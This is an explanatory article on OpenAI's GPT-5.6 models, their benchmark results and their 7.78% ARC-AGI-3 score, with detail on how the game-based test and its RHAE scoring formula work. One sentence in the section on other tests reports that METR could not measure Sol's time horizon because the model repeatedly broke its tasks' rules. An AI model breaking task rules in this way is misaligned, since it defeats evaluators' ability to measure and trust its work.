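# GPT-5.6 and its score on ARC-AGI-3

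## What OpenAI released in July 2026

GPT-5.6 is a family of three language models, programs that generate text in reply to text, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026. The largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, came first or close to first on many tests of programming, office work, web research and mathematics. It scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Players must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games, and the score compares the number of moves an AI needs with the number that people needed. No AI model had a higher verified score at the time, but the score is very low by human standards. The commentator Alberto Romero called the result "incredible for being good and incredible for being bad" in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

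### Preview and general release

A small group of companies got access to the models first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before launch, and it gave security as the reason. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those of Mythos, a model from Anthropic. Anthropic had just cut off access to its own strongest models under a Commerce Department directive.

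OpenAI agreed to the request and began a limited preview on 26 June. NDTV reported 20 partners in *Trump Tightens Grip On AI, Asks OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and objected to making it the default because it kept the best tools from the public and the people who defend computer networks.

During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would launch all three models that Thursday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description because an executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing of AI models and leaves the timing of a release to the company.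 OpenAI made changes before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "many changes" after the talks with the administration, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported on launch day. Newer OpenAI models have since replaced GPT-5.6, which leaves ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026).

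### How the models work

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a page of English is several hundred tokens. Sol accepts images and text but outputs only text. To run a command on a computer or make a move in a game, it writes the command or move, and other software carries it out.

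That other software is called the harness. It gives the model its task, passes on the model's replies, returns the results and determines what information stays available from one step to the next. A model that works in such a loop, choosing each action based on the result of the last one, is an agent. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another. Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI argued that this was true of its own low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

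A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the model is writing. All three sizes of GPT-5.6 have a window of 1,050,000 tokens, as OpenAI's *Compare models* shows, and up to 128,000 of those tokens can be output. Sol's knowledge ends on 16 February 2026, according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC-AGI-3 came out shortly after that date.

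A GPT-5.6 model can reason privately in a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes how the company trains the models to do this through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that leads to good results. The models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Reasoning uses tokens and time like any other output, so developers can choose how much they want through a setting called reasoning effort. The options on GPT-5.6 are none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max.

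OpenAI introduced the max level with this release. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, recommends max only for the hardest work and suggests comparing it with xhigh first, since the extra reasoning is not always worthwhile. A separate setting controls whether reasoning from earlier turns remains available on later ones, which can matter a good deal in a game of several hundred moves.

OpenAI also introduced ultra, which uses several agents instead of having one reason for longer. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), describes a default of four agents that work on parts of a task in parallel, after which the system combines their findings. This uses more tokens, but it produced better answers in less time than a single agent did on three benchmarks that OpenAI plotted. OpenAI used up to 16 agents on two of them. The approach suits work that divides into independent pieces, such as searching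 many websites.

### Sizes and prices

The number in each model's name indicates its generation, and the word indicates its size. Sol is the flagship and replaces the model that had no suffix in earlier GPT-5 families. Terra is a mid-priced model that OpenAI presents as competitive with GPT-5.5, the previous generation, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Ordinary users reach the models through ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. Businesses and researchers mostly use the API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its replies. OpenAI charges API customers per million tokens, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens.

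OpenAI cut the launch prices of Terra and Luna on 30 July, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). It cut Sol's launch price on 21 August, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

| Model | Input / output at launch | Input / output after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
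| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

*Prices per million tokens.*

Part of the saving came from Sol itself, which had rewritten, under human direction, some of the low-level code that runs the models. This helped OpenAI cut the cost of serving Sol by 20%.

### Results on other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. OpenAI's launch post has a table of nearly forty benchmark results. OpenAI chose which results to include, and a few come from its internal tests, but the table also includes some in which another model scored higher than Sol.

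Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional assignments from 55 fields. Sol scored 52.7% on it (the text of the same post gives 53.6%), compared with 46.9% for GPT-5.5 and 40.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, its closest rival overall. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well an agent operates a computer through typed commands, on tasks that require planning, repeated attempts and the coordination of several tools. Sol scored 88.8%, or 91.9% with ultra, up from 85.6% for GPT-5.5. BrowseComp tests how well an agent finds obscure facts on the web. Sol scored 90.4%, or 92.2% with ultra, compared with 88% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

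FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems in four tiers, the fourth of which is close to research level. Sol solved 83% of the fourth tier, about ten points more than GPT-5.5, while one of Anthropic's models solved 87.8%. OpenAI says Sol has also solved open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture.

Fable 5 was well ahead of Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on changes to real software projects, scoring 80% to Sol's 64.6%. Even Claude Opus 4.8, a cheaper Anthropic model, beat Sol with 69.2%. Fable 5 also led Sol on GDPval-AA, which compares models on professional work using Elo ratings, as in chess, but the scores of 1,760 and 1,748 are so close that each model would win about half the time.

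Artificial Analysis, which compares commercial models, supported OpenAI by testing GPT-5.6 before its release and published the results in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). On its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agentic work, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability, Sol at max effort scored 59, one point below Fable 5. Terra scored 55 and Luna 51. Sol cost $1.04 per task, which Artificial Analysis calculated was about a third of Fable 5's cost. OpenAI's post puts Sol's cost at roughly half of Fable 5's. Sol also ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents.

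Sol trailed Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a set of realistic office projects that industry experts had built. It scored 42% on the graders' criteria and Fable 5 scored 56%, although Sol's slides and spreadsheets looked better than those of any other model. Artificial Analysis also found little reason to buy Terra at its launch price, since at every effort level some setting of Sol or Luna did at least as well at the same or lower cost.

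The research group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. METR could not get a dependable figure for Sol because the model broke the rules of its tasks so often (METR, 2026).

### The ARC-AGI-3 result

The last row of OpenAI's table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 7.78% for Sol, 0.8% for Terra and 0.18% for Luna. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, matching the figure the ARC Prize Foundation had published in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Among competitors' models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with 1.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.42%. OpenAI notes that the Opus 4.8 result comes from a run at high effort rather than max, because no other result had been published, so the model might have scored somewhat higher at max.

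The row does not include Fable 5. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's dated list, has scores for Fable 5 on two older tests but none for ARC-AGI-3. Sol therefore leads only the models that had a score, which do not include Fable 5, the one model that matched it on most other work.

Set beside the other benchmarks, the row looks odd in a second way as well:

| Benchmark | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
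| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' Last Exam | 52.7% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 46.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.7% | 59.4% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 83% | 68.3% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.78% | 0.8% | 0.18% | 0.43% |

Luna, at a fifth of Sol's launch price, scores within about seven points of Sol on the first four tests. The sizes differ more clearly on FrontierMath. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored almost ten times as high as Terra and more than forty times as high as Luna. It also scored eighteen times as high as GPT-5.5, which it beat by only three points on Terminal-Bench. Ratios between scores this close to zero exaggerate the differences, since a little progress in a few games can multiply a score of 0.43%. Still, Sol was the only one of the four models to reach 1%.

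ARC Prize's two older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

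## How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come with worked examples. ARC-AGI-3 keeps the coloured grids but drops the examples. The player gets a board and a few controls, and learns what the controls do by trying them. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published when the test came out on 25 March 2026, describes a test with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

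### One turn

Each turn begins with a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. People see the frame as a picture, but a language model receives it as text, in which ARC Prize writes each cell's colour as a number from 0 to 15. A frame has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI counts about one token per character of grid, so one frame takes up as much of the context window as several pages of English.

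The player answers with one action. ARC Prize's *Actions* lists four keys for up, down, left and right, a fifth whose effect depends on the game, a click on any cell, and an undo. Most games offer only some of these. The player can see which actions are available, but not which cells respond to a click. A separate reset command restarts the level and is the only command that works after a game over.

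The game then returns the next frame, or several frames if something moves across the board. Nothing changes between turns, and a player can think for any length of time without using an action. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) points out that the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes each turn of a game as *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the state of the game at turn *t*, *a*ₜ is the player's action, and *T* is the game's program, which computes the next state. The player never sees *T*, and sees only the part of the state that the frame shows. To learn *T*, the player has to learn the game's mechanics, each of which pairs a condition with an effect, such as a figure turning when the player steps on a certain tile. The rule for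 winning has the same form, but its condition is met only once per level, so the player gets much less evidence about the goal than about anything else in the game.

A language model also receives a system prompt, an instruction at the start of the conversation. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), prints the prompt, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The other three sentences explain that the model should reply with the exact action it wants, that the harness will carry out the last action in the reply, and that the whole reply will stay available on the next turn. The prompt does not explain the keys, the colours, what counts as winning, or how the foundation scores the result. After each action the model gets the new frame and the current level number, and a rise in that number is the only confirmation that it has done something right.

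### A game from first level to last

In the public game ls20, for example, a player has to work out a lot from very little information. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) documents the game using replays of recorded playthroughs on the game's own program.

A new player starts without knowing any of the rules described here. The player uses the four direction keys to move around a board with walls. There is a small figure in the lower left corner of the screen and another inside the goal. The player can enter the goal only when the two figures match in shape, colour and orientation. Aioanei and colleagues call the figure in the corner the key. It has six possible shapes, four colours and four orientations, which makes 96 versions.

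On the first level, the key needs one turn to match the goal. The player wins the level by stepping once on a white plus on the floor, which turns the key, and then walking to the goal. White frames light up around the key and the goal when they match. A bar shrinks as the player moves, and the player loses a life when it runs out.

In Level 2, the key needs three turns, and the player has to step off the plus and back on for each turn after the first. Each move drains twice as much of the bar, although two new tiles refill it. The white frames no longer appear, so the player has to compare the figures by eye.

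Level 3 adds a tile that changes the key's colour and two strips that throw the player to the next wall. Level 4 adds a tile that changes the key's shape. The player has now seen every way to change the key, and the remaining levels make them harder to use. On level 5, one of the tiles moves along a track with every action, so the player has to reach it at the right moment. Level 6 has two goals, and all three kinds of tile move. On level 7, fog hides everything more than twenty cells from the player.

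| Level | Changes the key needs | Actions in six human recordings | Human baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 turn | 13 to 39 | 22 |
| 2 | 3 turns | 45 to 475 | 123 |
| 3 | 2 turns, 1 colour change | 43 to 128 | 73 |
| 4 | 3 colour changes, 1 shape change | 50 to 85 | 84 |
| 5 | 2 turns, 3 colour changes, 2 shape changes | 49 to 144 | 96 |

The six recordings come from workshops at Leibniz University Hannover. All of them end in a win on level 7, but one player needed 475 actions to get past level 2. ARC Prize scores an AI against a human baseline, a number of actions that comes from its own tests with other people. The baseline is 192 actions for level 6 and 186 for level 7.

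In another game, ft09, the player has nothing to steer and only clicks, choosing among 4,096 cells each turn instead of the four actions in ls20. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) explains that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Later levels add controls that change several tiles together.

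### Four abilities

ARC Prize designed the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The recordings of ls20 contain an example of each. Some examples come from people, and others come from a compressed version of Alibaba's language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that Aioanei and colleagues studied.

Exploration means acting to find something out. In nine of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key on the first level and then turned it again before entering the goal. In the session Aioanei and colleagues follow closely, the key already matched, and the second turn undid the match. That turn used extra moves, but it let the player see again what the plus does. The recordings don't show why people went back, and some may have had reasons other than exploration.

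Modelling means turning observations into an account of the rules that predicts what will happen next. In one game, the Qwen model stepped on the plus, noticed the flash that signals a match, and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal and completed the level. The model's theory was wrong but predicted the win as well as the correct theory would have. The model didn't write that "the plus was NEVER collected" until some turns later.

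The player also has to decide what to aim for, which ARC Prize calls goal-setting. On the first level the aim is to enter the goal, and matching the key is only a step towards it. In two games the Qwen model treated matching the key as the end of the level. It turned the key five times in one game and nine times in the other, when one turn would have been enough. The key has four orientations, so it matches again only every fourth turn.

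Planning and execution means finding a sequence of actions that leads to the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens. On level 3, the Qwen model wrote a small program to search for a route. The program used a rule for how quickly the bar shrinks, even though some of the model's own measurements contradicted that rule. It predicted that a route of 45 actions would leave eight cells in the bar, but the game ended at the 22nd action.

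A player can have one of these abilities without the next. The Qwen model mentioned the new colour tile at the start of level 3 in all four of its published games, and in one it used the words "color wheel". In three of the four, it still moved to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings of the current version, the player went to the colour tile before the plus.

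### Fluid intelligence and core knowledge

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. A doctor relies mostly on crystallised intelligence to recognise a common illness, but mostly on fluid intelligence to play a strange board game without the rulebook. Language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read, so a good score on a knowledge test is little evidence of how well they handle unfamiliar problems.

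The ARC tests are meant to measure fluid intelligence alone. Their creator, the AI researcher François Chollet, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's intelligence should be judged by how efficiently it acquires new skills, regardless of what it can already do. The foundation, which he co-founded, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

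No game can do without prior knowledge altogether. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 therefore restrict themselves to core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for the basic understanding of the world that people are born with or develop very early. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four parts of it:

- objects, which persist, move, collide and disappear behind one another;
- simple geometry and topology, such as symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside;
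- simple physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing;
- agents, meaning objects that act with a purpose.

The rules exclude numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and cultural conventions such as green for "go". The paper gives keys as an example of an excluded picture. Researchers use the name "key" for an abstract pattern in ls20. The studio has longer working titles for its games but publishes only a four-character code for each, because a title could give away what the game is about.

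The restriction is imperfect, because people who have played video games have seen shrinking bars and limited lives, and a language model may have read about them. But this familiarity does not help much with ls20's central problem, which is discovering that the figure in the corner has to match the one in the goal.

### Guarding against luck and memorisation

A player can sometimes win a game without understanding it by trying every action. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a preview competition with six early games. The winning program, StochasticGoose, narrowed the search by learning to predict which actions would change the picture and concentrating on those. It scored 12.58%.

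Rudakov and colleagues entered a program that mapped every position it reached and headed for the nearest action it had not yet tried, without any learning. In eight-hour runs, with up to 96,000 actions per game, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. It did badly on ls20 from level 3 onwards, where there were too many positions to map. The best entry built on a language model solved five levels of the three hidden games, one fewer than a program that pressed keys at random.

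For the full test, the designers limit the chance that random play will beat a level to 1 in 10,000. Their software explores each level automatically, maps its positions and the actions that connect them, and uses the map to calculate or at least bound that chance. The designers also require that a million random actions fail to beat any level after the first. First levels may exceed the limit because they serve as tutorials. On the first level of ls20, the chance is 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit. A long search also earns a low score, since the score depends on how many actions a player needs.

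To guard against memorisation, each game has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the collection. The designers check for overlap within the collection by comparing program lengths. Two games are too similar to count as separate tests if a single program can play both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, if each game can be played by its own 200-line program, the games are too similar if one program of 200 lines or fewer can play both.

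The most important safeguard is that most of the games are secret:

| Set | Games | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 25 | Demonstration; anyone can play them |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official scores of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition |

The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking, because ARC Prize has to send them to companies' servers to test their models. It shares the fully private games with only a very small number of partners. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), and are deliberately easier than the 110 hidden ones. The hidden games also use mechanics that hardly appear in the public set, so practice on the public games should not help much with them. By contrast, ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

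The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves, to show how little a public score can mean. The foundation's official leaderboard excludes public scores and harnesses built for the test.

### From static puzzles to games

These precautions grew out of the first two tests. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019 with Chollet's paper. Its grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best teams reached 30% in 2023, according to ARC Prize, and 53.5% in 2024.

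Language models also did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as they grew and improved on most other tests. That changed in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first models that reasoned at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve several steps or depend on context, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to the foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

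By July 2026, ARC Prize had scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which left little room to measure further progress on either test. The two people who tried the original private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, about the same as the model. ARC Prize suspects that models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, which would partly explain scores this high. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model ARC Prize had tested on it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

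ARC Prize says the two older tests measure "passive fluid intelligence." A static puzzle comes with examples chosen so that only one rule fits, and the solver can study them for as long as necessary without penalty. In a game, the evidence depends on what the player does. For example, a player who steps on the plus in ls20 once and doesn't check it afterward won't find out whether it is still there.

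ARC Prize divides a player's actions into exploration, to understand the rules, and execution, to reach the goal. Both count towards the total, so a player has to test enough ideas to avoid building on a mistake without wasting actions on testing every one. The player also has to remember early clues, because they arrive one at a time over hundreds of turns and finding a forgotten one again takes more actions.

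The format is still much tidier than most situations outside a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the mechanics are deterministic and that every level has a fixed goal. But a player can be wrong for a long time without noticing, because a win can make a false theory look true. The agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) completed the first level of another public game, wa30, on the theory that it was pushing boxes, then failed the second level with the same theory.

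## How the score is calculated

ARC Prize scores ARC-AGI-3 by Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). A player earns credit for each completed level and loses some of it for using more actions than people needed on their first try. *ARC-AGI-3* traces the idea to a measure from robotics, Success weighted by Path Length, which rates a robot on whether it reaches its destination and how direct its route is.

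### From actions to a percentage

The calculation starts with single levels. For a completed level, *h* is the human baseline, *a* is the number of actions the AI used, and *S* is the level score:

*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

The "min" takes the smaller of the two values. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 10 actions scores 100%, and one that needs 20 actions scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero.

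A model's thinking and tool use between moves don't count against its score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level does, because a reset counts as an action.

Published versions of the formula differ on whether the limit applies before or after squaring. The technical paper's formula limits the ratio *h* / *a* and then squares it. The order made no difference while the limit was 1, but ARC Prize raised it to 1.15 in April 2026, and limiting first would let a level earn up to 1.15 squared, or 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, which sets out the current rules, gives 1.15, or 115%, as the most that a level can earn, so the limit applies after squaring. *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scorer, gives the formula in that order too. An AI reaches the maximum once it uses about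 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

ARC Prize then combines the levels of a game, with each level's number as its weight. Level 1 counts once, level 2 counts twice, and so on. If the AI completes the first *k* of *n* levels, the game score *E* is

*E* = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) )

The first expression is the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels, and the game score can't exceed it. The second is the weighted average of the level scores.

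Suppose an agent finishes the first three levels of a five-level game and takes twice as many actions as the human on each. Each of those levels scores 25%. Their weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 out of 15, so the game score is 6/15 of 25%, or 10%. If the agent had matched the human number of actions on those levels, the game score would have been 40%. An agent that finishes only the first four levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it uses.

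Because level scores can exceed 100%, an agent can make up for a bad level by doing well on others. An agent that earns 25% on level 3 and 115% on each of the other four levels scores 97% for the game, compared with 85% if level scores stopped at 100%. *Witness* (2026), which applies RHAE to a different collection of puzzle games, points out that an agent can't make up for an unfinished level this way.

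The last step is a plain average. With *m* games, the total score *T* is

*T* = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*ₘ) / *m*

For the official scores of commercial models, *m* is 55, the number of semi-private games.

ARC Prize scores each level separately because a single comparison of total actions per game would let long levels outweigh short ones. In the public game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five. Five wasted actions add about 10% to the count on level 6 but more than double it on level 1. Separate scores also show where in a game an agent struggles.

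In official runs, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because a full test of a leading model could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026. On the first level of ls20, where the human baseline is 22 actions, the limit is 110. An agent that finishes right at the limit earns (1/5)², or 4%, for the level. The cut-off therefore removes very little credit on that level, but it also prevents the agent from attempting later levels. ARC Prize accepts that this may lower scores somewhat.

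### What 7.78% means

Sol's score of 7.78% across 55 games is equivalent to full credit on about 4.3 of them (0.0778 × 55). Different performances could produce a similar score. An agent could play four games at the human pace, make some progress in a fifth, and score nothing in the other 50. Another agent could complete every level of all 55 games but score only 7.7% because it took 3.6 times as many actions as the human on each level.

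The score combines the number of completed levels with the number of actions, so it is not the share of games that Sol solved, although people have read it that way. In The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero inferred from the 7.8% that the model "solves fewer than 1 in 10 games". That may well be true of Sol, but confirming it requires the game records.

Low scores are especially hard to interpret. In a seven-level game, the first level carries 1/28 of the weight. An agent that completed only the first level of every such game, using twice as many actions as the human, would score 0.9%, close to Terra's 0.8%. An agent that completed the first two levels with the same number of actions as the human would score 10.7%, more than Sol. The almost tenfold gap between Terra's and Sol's scores could therefore come from a modest difference in how far each model got and how many actions it used.

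### The penalty for extra actions

Squaring has a large effect on anyone who plays less efficiently than the baseline:

| Actions used, compared with the baseline | Level score without squaring | Level score with squaring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same number | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 67% | 44% |
| Twice as many | 50% | 25% |
| Three times as many | 33% | 11% |
| Five times as many | 20% | 4% |

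LessWrong forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the rule punishes below-human play quadratically "for no reason" and gives the hardest levels the most weight. In momom2's view, the test is not very informative about a model until the model is close to human performance, and RHAE is nearly a yes-or-no measure of whether an AI matches the best human.

Without squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. ARC Prize considers this too generous to distinguish near-human play from play that is clearly worse, and it also wants to discourage long searches by trial and error. Early levels carry less weight because they are easy by design and a player can sometimes get through them by luck.

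The reply justifies a penalty, but it doesn't show that the exponent should be 2. A power of 1.5 would also separate efficient players from inefficient ones, and the choice of exponent changes every score below 100%. But "yes-or-no" is an exaggeration, since an agent can earn 44% while using 50% more actions than the baseline. The objection is strongest at the bottom of the scale, where most models were in July 2026 and where real progress could raise a score by only a fraction of a percentage point.

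Squaring can account for only part of the credit Sol missed. Official runs stop at five times the baseline number of actions, so removing the square could multiply the credit for a level by at most five. Sol's score would be 39% if it had used all the allowed actions on every level it completed, and far lower if it had played most of them at close to the human pace. Later results suggest that the second case is more typical. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it could solve, but found that a leading model usually plays within the human range once it understands how a game works. Such a model must therefore miss most of its credit on levels it never finishes, which score zero with or without the square.

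The post also objects that the upper limit hides superhuman play. ARC Prize introduced the limit because of shortcuts. If people need 20 actions for a level and an AI finds a trick that takes two, the ratio is ten, and without a limit the squared score would be 10,000%, which would outweigh the rest of the game. With the limit, only the action counts show how far a model has passed the baseline. ARC Prize used them to establish that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, took fewer actions than people on most levels.

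### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested its games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games and played for 428 hours in total. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of people as 458.

A session lasted 90 minutes, and participants played about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game and could restart the current level but not return to an earlier one. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. Half of the attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. Participants received the same brief instruction as the AI models and knew which actions were available. Nobody told them that the games were part of an AI test.

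About ten people tried each game. A game qualified only if at least two of them, playing independently, completed every level. If fewer did, the designers watched the recordings to find out where people got stuck, then revised the game or dropped it. The finished test has 135 games, about a third of the candidates. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this selection.

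Participants received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they completed. People who sign up for paid puzzle sessions may be better at puzzles than the average person, or at least more willing to keep trying, which would overstate how well people do at the games. ARC Prize says it did not choose participants for their experience or ability with puzzles and that they differed in age, education, income and occupation. This reasonably answers the suspicion that the foundation hired experts, but it doesn't make the group representative, and ARC Prize itself calls it "a small uncontrolled panel".

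Two other features of the study affect the human baseline in opposite ways. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, often giving up on hard ones to try more of the easy ones, presumably to collect the bonus. Excluding these sessions raises the average performance, which makes the baseline harder to match. But the bonus rewarded people for finishing, not for saving actions, so testers could wander around a level until time ran out without losing money. This probably makes the baseline easier to match than if testers had known that moves counted. OpenAI notes that the models aren't told that moves count either.

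### From the second-best player to the median

When the test launched in March 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best human result on each level as the baseline. It ignored the best result as a possible outlier, but still wanted a strong standard. Three weeks later, on 14 April, it switched to the median, the middle result when players are ranked by number of actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists this change under the same date as the increase in the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. The new rules applied to Sol's result in July.

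By then, users had submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games, and ARC Prize had noticed two problems. First, in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach. Because scores were measured against the second-best player, one unlucky choice could ruin the score. Second, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level except one still finished below 100%, because the other levels could not make up the difference.

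According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is a small increase for a person, but most models were scoring below 1% at the time, so it could be as large as a model's whole score. The foundation also released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games that day, which is another reason to be careful when comparing public scores from before and after. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which tests an agent on the public games, leaves results from the older versions out of its comparison.

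The new baseline is the median result among only the people who completed the level, which makes it more demanding than a median of everyone who played. Someone who got stuck on level 3 has no effect on the baseline for level 3 or any later level. If the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results, so with four finishers it uses the third-best.

On late levels, the baseline can depend on very few people. Only two testers completed the public game bp35, and only two completed sp80. On the last level of each game, the slower of the two sets the baseline under the median rule, as they would have under the earlier second-best rule. Switching to the median rule therefore did not reduce the influence of luck on these levels, and the last level counts for more than any other.

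momom2 makes a related criticism, that the baseline is close to the best possible play in some games and far from it in others, so the same score can stand for different levels of skill. ARC Prize's reply is that a median based on real first attempts reflects typical competent play and is less sensitive to luck than a single record would be. This works well for a level that eight people finished. For one that two people finished, only more testing would help.

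### How well people score

Sol's 7.78% is quoted alongside three figures for human performance: 100%, 48% and more than 90%. The 100% comes from ARC Prize and is the share of games that at least two testers completed, not an RHAE score. The foundation's paper sets it beside AI scores of less than 1%, which invites readers to compare the two, although the AI scores measure how efficiently a model played on average. momom2 calls the pairing "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it produces the desired result. ARC Prize hid nothing, however, since it had published its formula and its entry rule.

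Individual testers often failed. ARC Prize's records for the public set show large differences between games:

| Public game | Attempts | Attempts that completed every level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| wa30 | 14 | 5 |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 |

Across the set, 42% of attempts reached the end. Many of the others got a long way. In seven attempts at bp35, for example, the player completed seven or eight of the nine levels.

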